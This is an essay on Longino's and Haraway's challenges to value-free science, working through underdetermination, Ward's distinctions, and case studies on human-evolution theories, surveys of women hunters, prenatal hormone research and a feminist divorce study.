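# Longino's and Haraway's arguments that research cannot be value-neutral, and their use on algorithms

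## The ideal of value-free science

The value-free ideal is the view that social, moral and political values should play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. It was once the mainstream position in the philosophy of science. In the 1980s and 1990s two American scholars, the philosopher Helen Longino and the biologist and historian of science Donna Haraway, argued against it. They held that such values enter even careful, honest scientific reasoning, and that objectivity must therefore mean something other than the absence of values. Philosophers have since applied their arguments to machine learning, in which software generalises from data.

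### What the ideal forbids and what it allows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* states the ideal this way: "Scientists should strive to minimize the influence of contextual values on scientific reasoning". Contextual values are, roughly, moral and political values, and "reasoning" covers gathering evidence and assessing or accepting theories. In *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, the philosopher Kevin Elliott starts from Heather Douglas's slightly narrower wording, which applies only to evaluating and accepting results.

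Both wordings leave out much of science. Almost everyone accepts that values influence which problems scientists choose and how people later use the answers. Zina Ward remarks in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* that governments rightly spend more on diseases that affect humans than on diseases that affect koalas. Ethical rules also limit methods, because the welfare of human or animal subjects can outweigh the demand for new knowledge. A defender of the ideal can accept those rules, since they restrict which experiments scientists may run without determining what the results show. The ideal is therefore compatible with an army funding research or a drug company choosing which disease to study.

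The ideal of value-free science is appealing because values can distort research. Supporters of a "German physics" under the Nazis condemned relativity because its inventors were Jewish. The Soviet state sentenced the biologist Nikolai Vavilov to death because his genetics did not match its ideology, and he died in prison. Studies biased towards the interests of the tobacco or drug companies backing them are less dramatic but probably more common. Longino herself acknowledges the ideal's appeal in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004). People want scientists to accept theories impartially rather than out of wishful thinking, and they want scientific claims to hold for everyone, whatever their culture.

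Longino also writes that feminists could appeal to the ideal to object that some research on women fell short of it. But the ideal also obliged them to accept whatever impartial methods showed, even if those methods showed that women have less biological aptitude for mathematics. She says this "so be it" attitude was among the things that led feminist philosophers to ask what grounds there were for calling science value-free.

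### Underdetermination

Suppose the police find Jones's fingerprints on the knife from a murder. The prints fit the hypothesis that Jones is the killer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they also fit his innocence, because he might have used the knife in the kitchen. A detective who counts the prints as evidence of guilt relies on a further belief, perhaps that only the killer handled the knife. Philosophers call such a belief a background assumption. They use the term underdetermination for any case in which the data are compatible with more than one hypothesis.

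Failed predictions leave the same sort of gap. An astronomer who finds a planet out of place can blame Newton's laws, the assumed number of planets, the estimate of the sun's mass, or the telescope. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument in 1906 and concluded that physicists have to fall back on what he called good sense.

Philosophers disagree about how deep the gap between evidence and theory goes. Some have in mind theories that no possible observation could tell apart. Longino's argument requires only that the data support rival hypotheses equally well, even if the hypotheses differ in some of their consequences. The philosopher John Norton doubts that evidence generally underdetermines theory, since he thinks facts about the subject matter, not value judgements, license inferences from data. One can leave that dispute unsettled and still accept the more modest claim that,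 when people must decide, the data are often compatible with more than one hypothesis.

The background assumptions that connect evidence to a hypothesis can be well-tested facts, but they can also be habits, guesses or prejudices. Longino argues that social values can enter research through these assumptions.

### Two kinds of value

Epistemic values are qualities of a theory that people take as signs that it is true. One clear example is accuracy. A tide table that predicts high water to within five minutes is better than one that is off by an hour, whatever anyone thinks about harbours or fishing. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who drew up the best-known list of such qualities, thought accuracy came nearest to being decisive. Contextual values are "group or individual preferences about what ought to be" (Longino, quoted in Vacura (2021), *Longino's Concept of Values in Science*),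 such as equality, public health and the conservation of nature. Longino first called epistemic values "constitutive", because they come from an understanding of the goals of science, and later called them "cognitive".

The ideal excludes only contextual values, so the name "value-free" is slightly misleading. Sterkenburg reports in *Values in Machine Learning* that the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, following Douglas, considers "epistemic-values-only-in-scientific-inference ideal" a more apt label, though it has not become common.

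Longino came to doubt that the line between the two kinds of values holds for qualities such as simplicity. She does not extend this doubt to accuracy. Vacura takes her to hold that agreement with data is the "least defensible" basis for assessing theories, but her phrase was "least defeasible", which means hardest to overturn and is nearly the opposite.

### Do, cannot, should not

People who say that science is not value-free may mean that values do influence results, that nobody can keep them out, or that nobody should try to. They often shift between these claims, although each needs its own argument.

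Few people dispute that values influence scientific results. Sober, in *Evidence and Value Freedom*, lists the denial of this influence as an absurdity and doubts that any philosopher ever denied it, since scientists are people. But value freedom is an ideal, and scientists' failure to meet it does not show that the ideal is wrong. Elliott makes this point about underdetermination, arguing that values may have filled the gap between data and theory without doing so legitimately. A defender of the ideal can tell scientists to suspend judgement until evidence and epistemic values alone justify their assumptions. Elliott reports with approval Justin Biddle's reply that such gaps are far too common for this advice to be practical.

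The claim that nobody can keep values out of science is a claim about what is possible. The usual argument is that evidence and epistemic values leave some choices open, so a contextual value must settle them. Gregor Betz, who defends the value-free ideal, replied that the scientist could roll a die instead. P. D. Magnus objected that a decision to randomise is itself practical and driven by values. For example, someone who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants does so because they want lunch and do not want to spend long deciding.

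Even if Magnus is right that value-free science is impossible, the ideal might still stand, because its defenders ask scientists only to get as close to it as they can. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel states the norm as avoiding significant non-epistemic judgements "as much as possible". A hospital that cannot eliminate infections still has reason to reduce them. Magnus's claim would defeat the ideal only if trying to avoid such judgements made no difference.

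The direct challenge to the ideal is that scientists should not try to keep values out, because they reason worse when they do. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that good scientific reasoning logically requires non-epistemic values, even in its internal stages, largely because wrong conclusions do harm. This raises the question of whose values may come in, and how far. Sikorski (2024) argues that anyone who allows values into science must also accept as legitimate some things that nearly everyone condemns, such as questionable research practices. Anderson, in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, agrees that underdetermination alone does not distinguish good guidance from bad, and proposes the test that values guide research illegitimately when they drive it to a predetermined conclusion. This seems the right sort of answer to Sikorski, but applying the test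 means finding out whether a result could have come out otherwise, which is seldom easy to see from published papers.

There is a core of the ideal that most critics could keep, and Sober isolates it with a little decision theory. A doctor must decide whether to believe that a drug is safe. Let *w* be the value of believing it safe when it is, and *x* the value of believing it safe when it is not. Let *y* and *z* be the values of not believing it in those same two situations, and let *p* be the probability that the drug is safe. If *w* is greater than *y*, believing has the higher expected value exactly when

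*p* / (1 − *p*) > (*z* − *x*) / (*w* − *y*).

If, for illustration, *w* = 10, *x* = −90 and the other two values are zero, the right-hand side is 9, so believing is the better option only if *p* is above 0.9. Anyone who knew that the doctor ought to believe in the drug's safety could then infer that it is very probably safe, but nobody can know what the doctor ought to believe without already having information about *p*. In other cases the belief does good whether or not it is true, as William James thought of belief in God. The right-hand side is then negative, and the inequality gives no information about *p*. Sober concludes that judgements about the good or harm of believing something supply no new information about its probability.

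Sober's conclusion is compatible with much of what the critics say. Values might still affect how much evidence a person demands or which background assumptions they adopt. Elliott reports that most scholars working on the question no longer think the traditional ideal is tenable. Brown, who has reviewed the recent defences and finds them inadequate, describes a near consensus against it.

### Four ways for a choice to be value-laden

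Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "value-laden" means. *On "Value-Laden" Science* (Ward, 2021) distinguished four ways values can relate to choices, and any one of them can hold for a choice without the others.

Values can be causes of researchers' choices. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health, worried that biomedical researchers had neglected female animals, adopted a policy that encouraged them to break down their data by sex. A laboratory that now does so is influenced by someone's concern for equality, even if nobody in the laboratory shares that concern or has heard of it. Values can also be goods that a choice affects. When local governments order evacuations based on a storm-surge model, the modellers' technical decisions affect human lives, whatever the modellers intended.

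The other two relations concern reasons. A parasitologist who specialises in chestnut blight because it devastated her home town is motivated by a contextual value. A value can also justify a choice. A count of the ants in Ward's back garden and a study of the COVID-19 spike protein would both produce new knowledge, but human health justifies funding the protein study. A value can justify a choice without motivating it. In Ward's example, the suffering of animals justifies Peter's decision to give up meat, but he does it to fit in with his vegetarian friends.

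A critic of the value-free ideal wins too easily if "value-laden" means only that values were among the causes of a choice, or that the choice affects things people care about. Sterkenburg sets out Ward's reasoning, which concerns choices where a mistake would have practical consequences. Values influence the decision to pursue a project, so they are among the causes of everything that follows in it. It is also close to a tautology that such choices affect goods in the world. Defenders of the ideal conceded both points at the start, when they accepted that values may influence which topics scientists study and how results are applied.

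The same distinctions show when tossing a coin is a good objection. It doesn't answer the claim that a choice will affect people's lives, since a choice made by coin toss affects them too. It does answer the claim that a contextual value must be the scientist's motive for picking one option over the other. Ward thinks it also avoids the claim that only a contextual value could justify the pick, but only because someone who tosses a coin has given up on justifying the result.

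A critic of the ideal therefore does best to look for values among the motives or justifications for accepting a hypothesis. Causes also matter when they are specific, as when a particular value led researchers to adopt one assumption and a different assumption would have favoured a rival theory. The general claim that some value is among the causes of a theory is trivial. Elliott reads Longino as making roughly the specific kind of claim, that values partly guided or influenced the assumptions, so Longino's case depends on the historical detail.

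### Longino and Haraway

Helen Longino, born in 1944, earned a bachelor's degree in English literature at Barnard College and a doctorate in philosophy at Johns Hopkins University in 1973, with a dissertation on inference and scientific discovery. She was active in the women's liberation movement and helped to establish women's studies at several institutions. She taught at Mills College, Rice University and the University of Minnesota before moving to Stanford in 2005. She set out her position mainly in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), which examines theories of human evolution and of the effects of prenatal hormones. *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) and *Studying Human Behavior* (2013) followed. She works as an analytic philosopher and usually asks what makes a given piece of data evidence for a given claim.

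Donna Haraway, also born in 1944, came to the subject from biology, in which she took a doctorate at Yale in 1972. Her dissertation, on the metaphors that guided embryologists, became her first book, *Crystals, Fabrics, and Fields* (1976). She taught at the University of California, Santa Cruz, from 1980. "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) made her famous well outside the study of science. Her most relevant works here are the essay "Situated Knowledges" (1988) and *Primate Visions* (1989), a history of research on monkeys and apes. Longino analyzes individual inferences, while Haraway is more likely to ask who was observing, from what position, and what story they expected to find.

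Longino and Haraway both kept the word objectivity but redefined it. For Longino, objectivity belongs to a community and depends on how its members deal with criticism. For Haraway, an account of the world can be objective only if others can name and question the position it is given from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science* observes that people accuse feminists of outright hostility to science more often than feminists embrace it, and Longino and Haraway are good examples of feminists who don't.

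Whether Longino's and Haraway's arguments succeed depends on the case, and each case raises three questions: where the evidence left a choice open, what settled that choice, and whether that was a social value and, if so, whether it served as a cause, a motive or a justification. Jones's fingerprints on the knife were consistent with both murder and cooking. If a neighbour saw him slicing bread with it that morning, the detective can explain the prints with a fact, and the case does not count against the ideal. If the detective decides Jones is guilty out of dislike for people of his class, a contextual value has settled the matter as a cause, perhaps as a motive, and certainly not as a justification. The case is harder to classify if the detective assumes, like everyone else at the station, that men like Jones do not cook. Anyone could check that factual belief, but nobody at the station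 has thought to, possibly in part because of their views about whether men should cook.

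## How the same stone tools supported two theories of human evolution

Longino developed her argument through case studies, and the clearest is about human origins. In 1983 she and the biologist Ruth Doell published *Body, Bias, and Behavior*, an article about human evolution and prenatal hormones, two subjects she returned to in *Science as Social Knowledge*. The evolutionary example concerns chipped stones that early members of the human lineage left behind about two million years ago. Researchers who assume the stones were hunting weapons can count them as evidence that men's hunting drove human evolution, while those who assume they were used to prepare plant food can count them as evidence that women's gathering did.

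### Man the hunter and woman the gatherer

Darwin thought that upright walking, large brains and tool use arose together and that hunting shaped all three. The best-known modern version of the theory appeared in *Man the Hunter*, a book published in 1968 after a conference in Chicago. Venkataraman, Hagen and colleagues report in *The Meanings and Dividends of Man the Hunter* (2026) that two of the book's contributors, Sherwood Washburn and C. S. Lancaster, argued that regular hunting began with our genus, *Homo*. They used it to explain tools, cooperation among men and lasting bonds between couples. In their account, men had to work together to kill and butcher a large animal, and they shared the meat with women and children.

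Supporters of the hunting theory also used it to explain why the human lineage lost its large canine teeth. Male apes threaten and fight with their canines, and supporters reasoned that males who carried weapons no longer needed large ones.

In the 1970s the anthropologists Nancy Tanner and Adrienne Zihlman, who had been Washburn's student, proposed the woman-the-gatherer theory. In their account, food became harder to find as grassland replaced forest. This affected mothers most, because they needed enough food to carry and nurse a child, and later to feed it. They argued that women were therefore the first to use tools regularly, with sticks for digging up roots and slings or baskets for carrying food and babies. Sharing began between mothers and their children, and canines shrank because females preferred to mate with sociable males who fought less.

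Fossils provided little evidence for choosing between these theories. A skeleton can show how a person walked, but not whether women or men supplied most of the food. Digging sticks and skin bags rot, so the tools that mattered most to the gathering theory would have left no trace.

Living foragers, people who live on wild plants and animals, provided much richer data, though about the twentieth century. Richard Lee, one of the organisers of the Chicago conference, reported that women gathered 60 to 80 per cent, by weight, of the food eaten by the !Kung of the Kalahari. Another participant, James Woodburn, had studied the Hadza of northern Tanzania. According to the review *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, he found that the men seldom caught large game and that the women fed themselves and their children on plants they collected separately. If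 early humans lived as the !Kung and the Hadza do, both findings counted against the idea that early men supported their families with meat.

Several contributors to the same book doubted that. One pointed out that most surviving foragers live on poor land and have long dealt with more complex societies. Venkataraman and colleagues add that all the foragers anthropologists have described, except Indigenous Australians, have a long history of contact with farmers or herders. Anyone who draws conclusions about the first humans from the Hadza therefore has to assume which features of Hadza life are old.

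### Longino's argument in four steps

Longino draws a general argument from cases like this one.

1. *Data support a hypothesis only given background assumptions.* Data and hypotheses usually describe different things. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), gives the example of data that consist of correlations and a hypothesis about causes. A chipped edge and a theory about what drove the evolution of a species are further apart still. As with Jones's fingerprints, a further belief has to connect them, here one about what the stone was for.
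2. *Data and logic do not fix those assumptions.* The shape of a stone is compatible with both uses. A researcher can look for more data about the assumption itself, but those data will count as evidence only given further assumptions.
3. *The assumptions can carry contextual values.* People who take it for granted that men do the important work in a society may find it obvious that the important tools belonged to men.
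4. *Good method alone therefore cannot guarantee that values are absent.* An archaeologist can measure every stone correctly, report every find and make no error of logic, and still reach a conclusion that depends on such an assumption. In *Science as Social Knowledge* Longino argues that any method powerful enough to support theories of real scope will have this weakness.

Longino calls this position contextual empiricism. It is empiricist because observation and experiment remain the firmest ground for judging a theory, and contextual because the same data can be evidence for different hypotheses when people bring different assumptions to them.

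Supporters of hunting theories could accept much of this. John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who defended their own version of the hunting hypothesis in 1987, wrote that "a model gives data meaning". They suggested telling good models from bad ones by looking for things that nobody had looked for before. Their example was the small shift in a star's apparent position during an eclipse, which astronomers looked for because Einstein's theory predicted it.

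The four steps show only that values can enter research through background assumptions. Showing that they must would require the further premise that only a contextual value could ever lead a scientist to choose one assumption over another. The stone tools do not support that premise, because an archaeologist might assume they were used for butchering simply because she found the first ones among broken animal bones.

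### Was a social value at work?

Concern about how people portrayed women probably helped motivate the woman-the-gatherer theory. Zihlman (2012), in *The Real Females of Human Evolution*, describes the theory as a counter to man-the-hunter. The chapter *Woman the Gatherer*, a history of the anthropologists behind the theory, reports that many of those who opposed the view that male authority was universal were women at the start of long careers. Their motives don't determine whether the theory is true, and its supporters also had Lee's figures as evidence.

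The hunting theory is harder to judge. Washburn and Lancaster mentioned that people soak, boil and grind plant foods, but, as Venkataraman and colleagues note, they did not say that in foraging societies women typically do this work. They also passed over women's cooperation, although another chapter of the same book described women hunting among the Ainu of Japan. It is plausible that ideas about men and women in the 1960s were a cause of these omissions. Nothing in them shows a motive, and there is at least one duller explanation: the chapter was a late addition that nobody had presented or discussed at the conference. (Lee later said that "Man" in the title was a humanistic term for all people. Some participants disliked it even then.)

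Only part of the book argues for man-the-hunter. Scientific American's *The Theory That Men Evolved to Hunt and Women Evolved to Gather Is Wrong* presents the volume as arguing that hunting drove human evolution, and calls for burying the theory. Venkataraman and colleagues reply that a minority held this view, and that Lee's result on the importance of gathering is widely considered the conference's most lasting one. The book that gave the theory its name therefore also contained evidence against it.

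Longino and Doell thought the data did not require accepting either the hunting theory or the gathering theory. The gathering theory was useful to them because it exposed an assumption in the hunting theory that had been easy to miss when there was no alternative.

### Intemann's objection

In *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values in Science* (2005), the philosopher Kristen Intemann objected that a gap between data and theory shows that scientists need assumptions, but not that those assumptions must be values. "These stones were weapons" is a factual claim, true or false whatever anyone thinks about men and women, and a scientist who wants to rely on it should look for evidence. Intemann thought feminist commitments could have a legitimate role in science, so she was not defending the value-free ideal, but she considered the gap a poor argument for that role.

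The history of another hunting theory supports her point. The anatomist Raymond Dart studied bones from Makapansgat, a South African cave where remains of the early human relative *Australopithecus* lay among antelope bones. Science for the People's *Re-Examining the Anthropological Records* recounts that he noticed a disproportionate number of antelope jaws and upper arm bones, many with chipped ends, and decided that *Australopithecus* had selected them as weapons. Washburn himself objected in the 1950s that *Australopithecus* was more likely prey than predator. The archaeologist C. K. Brain later found signs at three other South African sites that large carnivores had preyed on *Australopithecus*. Researchers could challenge Dart's assumption with facts about carnivores, without first settling a question about values.

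Intemann's objection seems to me decisive against the stronger conclusion that values must fill the gap. The best reply on Longino's behalf is that her four steps never needed that conclusion. They require only that social values can cause scientists to accept an assumption about matters of fact. It is good advice to rely on well-supported assumptions, but scientists can follow it only for assumptions they have noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Philosophy of Biology* (2011) quotes Longino's explanation that some went unnoticed because the long devaluation of women's voices had protected sexist assumptions from scrutiny. She therefore looks for a remedy in criticism from people with different assumptions, rather than in greater care by individual scientists.

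The reply has a drawback, because someone who holds the value-free ideal can agree with all four steps and conclude that science needs more critics to remove its values.

### What the stones and a burial have shown since

If Intemann is right that the assumptions are factual, later evidence should be able to test them. It has tested the ones about the chipped stones. Cut marks on animal bones show that early humans butchered carcasses, and Venkataraman and colleagues report evidence that *Homo*, and perhaps other early human relatives, also processed plants with stone tools. Tooby and DeVore's advice to look for new consequences was sound, but here the new evidence confirmed both sides' assumptions about how the tools were used, so it could not be used to decide between the theories.

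A cut mark also doesn't show the sex of the person who made it. Researchers still disagree about when men and women began to do different work. Proposals range from the Pliocene, which ended about 2.6 million years ago, to the Holocene, which began less than 12,000 years ago. Venkataraman and colleagues think that women probably specialised in plants and small animals while men more often went after large game and honey, and that the division shifted with local conditions. Studies of apes have given the gathering theory a little support. Zihlman points out that researchers were only beginning to understand female primates when she and Tanner proposed the theory, and have since watched female chimpanzees use tools, hunt and pass on skills. But drawing conclusions about early humans from chimpanzees also requires a background assumption.

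Graves can connect a tool with a person of known sex. In 2020 Randall Haas and colleagues described a burial about 9,000 years old at Wilamaya Patjxa, in the Peruvian Andes. Proteins in the teeth showed that the person, aged 17 to 19, was female. She was buried with 24 stone objects, including seven that looked like projectile points. Most of the 24 objects were in a pile, as if they had been in a bag. Haas and colleagues also reviewed other early burials in the Americas and found eleven females buried with tools for hunting big game. They estimated that women might have made up as many as half of the big-game hunters there.

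Sceptics had suggested instead that the points might have been household knives, or that men might have placed them in the grave as offerings. Smallwood, Haas and Jennings examined the points under a microscope at up to 500 times magnification in *Lithic usewear confirms the function of Wilamaya Patjxa projectile points* (2023). All seven had polish at the tip and fine lengthwise scratches, as a point acquires when it strikes a target. The wear faded towards the base, where a shaft would have covered the stone. Five of the seven had also been used as knives.

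The points were weapons that had been used before they were put in the grave. The wear on them does not show who used them, and men might have given the woman their own tools. Smallwood and colleagues consider this unlikely because people in many cultures bury the dead with objects that match their gender and work, and because the explanation is more complicated than their own. Their conclusion also depends on a background assumption, although this one is much better supported than a guess about what a chipped stone was for.

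We can check whether ideas about gender are influencing that step by comparing her grave with that of a man buried at the same site at about the same time, who had two points with him. His grave goods and hers should count equally as evidence of hunting. According to *The Myth of Man the Hunter* (Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues, 2023), researchers have often failed this check by presuming that points in a man's grave are hunting tools but being harder to persuade when the grave is a woman's. This is the kind of criticism Longino has in mind, and it requires no new data.

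None of this bears on the question Longino and Doell discussed, because a woman who hunted deer 9,000 years ago lived long after humans had evolved upright walking, large brains and small canines.

### Counting the societies in which women hunt

Anderson and colleagues, a team of biologists in Seattle, studied how common women's hunting has been in recent times. They read ethnographers' reports on 391 foraging societies from a database and found explicit information on who hunted in 63 of them. Women hunted in 50 of those 63, or 79 per cent. For 41 of the 50, the reports showed whether women set out to hunt or just took animals they came across, and in 36 they set out to hunt. The press widely covered the article as a refutation of man-the-hunter.

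In 2024, Venkataraman led a critique titled *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real*. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams sums up the main complaints in *Is "Man the Hunter" a Myth?* He writes that the survey missed many societies in which women hunt little or not at all, and that it counted some societies as having women hunters when they had none. It also scored each society yes or no, which hid large differences in how much men and women hunted.

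Later that year Anderson and colleagues published a *Correction* (2024) that added page numbers for their sources and explained their rules. They counted any killing of a land vertebrate or a bird as hunting, even if the ethnographer had used another word, such as "acquiring" goanna lizards. They left out any society for which they could not establish the hunters' gender, which could raise or lower the figure. An ethnographer who saw only men hunt may have written "the hunters" without giving their gender, while one who saw a woman spear a pig would probably have mentioned it.

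Tiwi women in northern Australia regularly hunted small animals and left large game to men, but the survey's yes-or-no score counts the Tiwi simply as a society in which women hunt. The survey's own numbers also show how often women hunted large game. Anderson and colleagues recorded the size of the women's prey for 45 societies and found no women hunting in another 13. Women hunted large game in 17 of these 58 societies, or 29 per cent.

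| Question put to the survey's data | Societies with an answer | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did women kill any land vertebrate or bird? | 63 | 50 (79%) |
| Did women hunt large game? | 58 | 17 (29%) |

If each society was coded correctly, both figures are right, but they measure different things. Anderson and colleagues set out to refute the belief that men exclusively hunt and women exclusively gather, and any society with women hunters is evidence against that. But the 79 per cent figure doesn't show which sex does most of the hunting. Even Smallwood and colleagues, who argue that women hunted in the ancient Andes, accept that hunting large game has been men's work among recent foragers, with rare exceptions.

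I think the new data did shrink the gap. Nobody in this dispute now claims that women never hunt, and page numbers let anyone check whether a given society was miscoded. The remaining disagreement is now largely about how to define hunting. Venkataraman and colleagues cite the anthropologist Robert Kelly for another way to divide the work, between risky and reliable ways of getting food. Under that scheme, a woman who regularly catches lizards might be grouped with a woman who digs roots rather than with a man stalking an antelope.

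Anderson and colleagues wrote that they hoped to shift stereotypes about labour, so a social value was among the motives for the study. That value need not have determined the coding, because a yes-or-no score is also the quickest way to test a claim that contains the word "exclusively". The earlier decision to measure women's importance by whether they hunted at all may reflect a value. Venkataraman and colleagues quote a criticism that related work on women hunters assumes hunting to be "a superior, more-desirable activity", a view many women in foraging societies do not share. The ethnographer Polly Wiessner, interviewed for Noema's *The 'Man The Hunter' Myth Won't Go Away*, says that men do most of the hunting among the foragers she describes, and that the women decide where the group will live because that choice depends on the plants.

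## Whether political values may decide between theories of prenatal hormones

Longino and Doell's 1983 article also examined how hormones before birth affect later behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this work informed Longino's whole account of science. In the case of stone tools, she objected that social values had shaped assumptions nobody noticed. Her argument about hormones went further. She judged that the evidence did not decide between two theories of the brain, and she defended choosing one partly for political reasons.

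### From guinea pigs to girls with CAH

Androgens are hormones, such as testosterone, that male fetuses produce in much larger amounts than female fetuses. In 1959 Charles Phoenix and three colleagues injected pregnant guinea pigs with testosterone. As adults, the daughters were more likely to mount other animals and less likely to adopt the female mating posture. Phoenix and his colleagues concluded that androgens organise the nervous system early in life, and that adult hormones then activate the behaviour this organisation makes possible.

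Experiments on rats showed how much the timing of hormone exposure matters. Adult female rats release luteinizing hormone, which is involved in ovulation, in a regular cycle. Oxford University Press' *Further Development 6.9*, an online textbook supplement, describes how giving females testosterone four days after birth abolishes this cycle. Males develop the cycle if researchers remove their testes within a day of birth.

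Researchers cannot run such experiments on people, so they study girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH). In this inherited condition, the adrenal glands produce too much androgen, starting before birth, and many of the girls are born with partly masculine genitals. Treatment can bring their hormones close to normal soon after birth, so the high exposure occurs largely in the womb.

John Money and Anke Ehrhardt ran the best-known early studies, at Johns Hopkins University. Their book *Man & Woman, Boy & Girl* (1972) describes 15 girls with CAH and 10 others whose mothers had taken synthetic hormones to prevent miscarriage, which acted like androgens on the fetus. Money and Ehrhardt matched each girl with an unaffected girl of similar age, IQ and family background, then interviewed the girls and their mothers. Eleven of the 15 girls with CAH and nine of the other 10 counted as tomboys,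 far more than among the matched girls. The exposed girls liked energetic outdoor play, cared little for dolls, and more often put a career ahead of marriage when they imagined adult life. In 1974 Ehrhardt and Susan Baker compared 17 girls with CAH with 11 unaffected sisters and found much the same pattern.

The samples were small, but the measure was probably the bigger weakness. Much of the evidence came from families' reports to interviewers who knew which girls had the condition, and people judge whether a girl is a tomboy by what they expect of girls. The biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling argues in *Sexing the Body* that beliefs about gender affect what scientists come to know about sex. Money and Ehrhardt were aware of the distinction between sex and gender, which she credits them with popularising.

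### Two models of the brain

Longino calls the theory behind this research the linear-hormonal model. It holds that androgens shape the fetal brain, and that the brain's structure gives the child certain dispositions that show in behaviour years later.

A researcher who treats the tomboy figures as evidence for this model must make at least three assumptions. The first is that the hormone helps cause the behaviour. Longino points out that a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour supports a causal claim only if hormones regulate the process in question, and are not effects or by-products of it. The second is that people resemble guinea pigs in the relevant way. Oxford University Press' *Further Development 6.7* gives a reason to doubt this: rodents have many behaviours specific to one sex, while most human behaviours overlap between the sexes. The third is that nothing between birth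 and the interview explains the difference, although the parents knew about the diagnosis and had often seen the genitals.

In *Science as Social Knowledge*, Longino argues that the research also rests on assumptions about human action and agency that have little to do with gender. If a girl climbs trees because of a disposition formed in the womb, her own reasons play no part in the explanation.

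The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman proposed the rival model, most fully in *Neural Darwinism* (1987). In his model, the developing brain grows many varied groups of connected nerve cells. Experience then selects among them by strengthening useful connections and weakening others. Selection continues throughout life, so no early event permanently fixes the brain's organisation. Edelman could cite experiments on adult monkeys that had lost a finger, in which the patch of cortex that had responded to that finger began to respond to touch on the neighbouring fingers.

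Longino and Doell extended this theory from touch to behaviour. They suggested that a person's self-image and intentions could help reshape her brain, and so help cause what she does. This requires its own assumptions, namely that mechanisms found in perception also govern complicated social behaviour and that conscious intentions have effects. The interviews with tomboys tested neither assumption.

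### Letting politics guide the choice

Feminist politics presupposes that people can examine the roles they grew up with and change them. Longino thought the linear-hormonal model left little room for that. The data were compatible with both that model and Edelman's, so she and Doell let their political commitments guide the choice, and preferred Edelman's. She accepted that data constrain which models anyone may consider. She also had a less political reason for her preference. Nearly everyone has the experience of deliberating and choosing, and a model with room for agency does not have to explain that experience away.

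In Ward's terms, a contextual value was both the motive for preferring a model and part of the model's justification. Its role was therefore much more direct here than in the case of the stone tools.

The argument assumes that a preference caused by hormones leaves no room for choice, and hormone researchers can reject that premise. A girl who likes toy trucks can still decide what to do about it, just as someone with a sweet tooth can still decide what to eat for lunch. The selection among groups of nerve cells that Edelman describes is also as physical a process as the action of testosterone, so anyone who fears that brain mechanisms rule out choice has much the same reason to fear his.

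In essays of the early 1990s, the philosopher Susan Haack made the more basic objection that feminist science was wishful thinking, since nobody can learn that something is true from the premise that it ought to be. She thought that if the evidence does not decide between two models, scientists should admit that they do not know and look for more evidence. She also expected politically committed researchers to become closed-minded and, as Anderson reports, to reject any evidence against a conclusion they had already reached.

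In her first reply, in 1995, Elizabeth Anderson argued that Haack had wrongly assumed that values could gain influence only at the expense of evidence. Researchers, Anderson argued, look for significant truths, not just any truths. On her account, values help to settle which questions are significant and what a good answer has to cover, while evidence settles whether the answer is true. This convincingly defends a lot of feminist research, but it less clearly defends Longino and Doell, because the two models are different answers to a question about how the brain works.

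One way to defend their choice is to treat it as a decision about what to work on. Chau (2015), in *Far from Value-Free*, follows the philosopher Hugh Lacey in distinguishing between adopting a research strategy and accepting a theory. A feminist may study behaviour with Edelman's model because she hopes to learn how people can change. But she should judge the resulting theories only by their accuracy and other cognitive values, and if they keep failing, she should look for another strategy. Chau thinks Longino's criticism of the hormone research fits this scheme well.

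Haack's charge fails on that reading, because investigating a hypothesis one hopes is true is not wishful thinking. But the reading also makes Longino's position much less radical. Chau insists that the scheme differs from the value-free ideal because values shape methods as well as topics. Even so, it keeps the ideal's central prohibition, which depends on a distinction between cognitive and social values that Longino came to doubt.

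### Could the answer have come out otherwise?

Anderson returned to wishful thinking in the 2004 article that proposed the test of predetermined conclusions. Nobody suspects feminists of believing that women are already free from rape and poverty just because feminists think they ought to be. The suspicion is that feminists will accept factual claims that would support their values, such as the claim that women's scarcity among political leaders has nothing to do with innate ability. A critic who suspects this concedes that facts can count for or against values. People do revise their values in light of experience, as when someone who longed for political office wins it and finds the life intolerable. Anderson concludes that the real danger is dogmatism, which is a fault in how people hold beliefs and isn't specific to values.

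If people can reshape their own conduct, that is the kind of fact that supports feminist values. Anderson's argument therefore does not clear Longino and Doell of suspicion, but it shows that they would be cleared only if research guided by their preference could produce results that go against it.

Anderson's evidence that such research exists is *Separating Together* (1997), a study of divorce by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and four colleagues. Earlier researchers had often compared divorced families with married ones and looked for harm. Stewart's team thought this was like judging hospitals by comparing the health of people inside them with the health of people outside. As feminists, they also doubted that one kind of family suits everyone. They asked instead how people's experiences of divorce differed and changed over time. They treated divorce as a possible opportunity for growth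 as well as a loss.

Their values affected what they measured. Because they thought people have some authority to judge their own lives, they asked about feelings as well as illness and money. Seventy per cent of the women said their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many had lower incomes than before but were pleased to control the money they had. These reports are weak evidence that anyone's personality improved, but good evidence of how the women saw their lives, which a study that recorded only income would have missed.

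The team's values did not determine what the data showed. Some children seemed to do worse when their fathers visited regularly, which the team did not want to find. They analysed the data further and traced the harm to families in which the parents were still fighting, so that regular visits led to regular arguments. They then decided to examine results they liked just as critically, including the finding that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full-time. This was true of mothers who had previously had jobs, but those who had stayed at home did worse if they went out to work.

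Anderson contrasts this with the work of Judith Wallerstein, a clinical psychologist who argued that divorce scars children for life. Wallerstein drew families from a clinical setting, where people who are coping badly are overrepresented, while Stewart's team drew theirs from divorce court records. Anderson faults Wallerstein's sample but considers it legitimate to think of divorce as a loss, even if doing so directs attention to one side of the subject, just as genetic tests for cancer reveal little about diet's role in the disease. A fair sample could still have shown that the losses were small.

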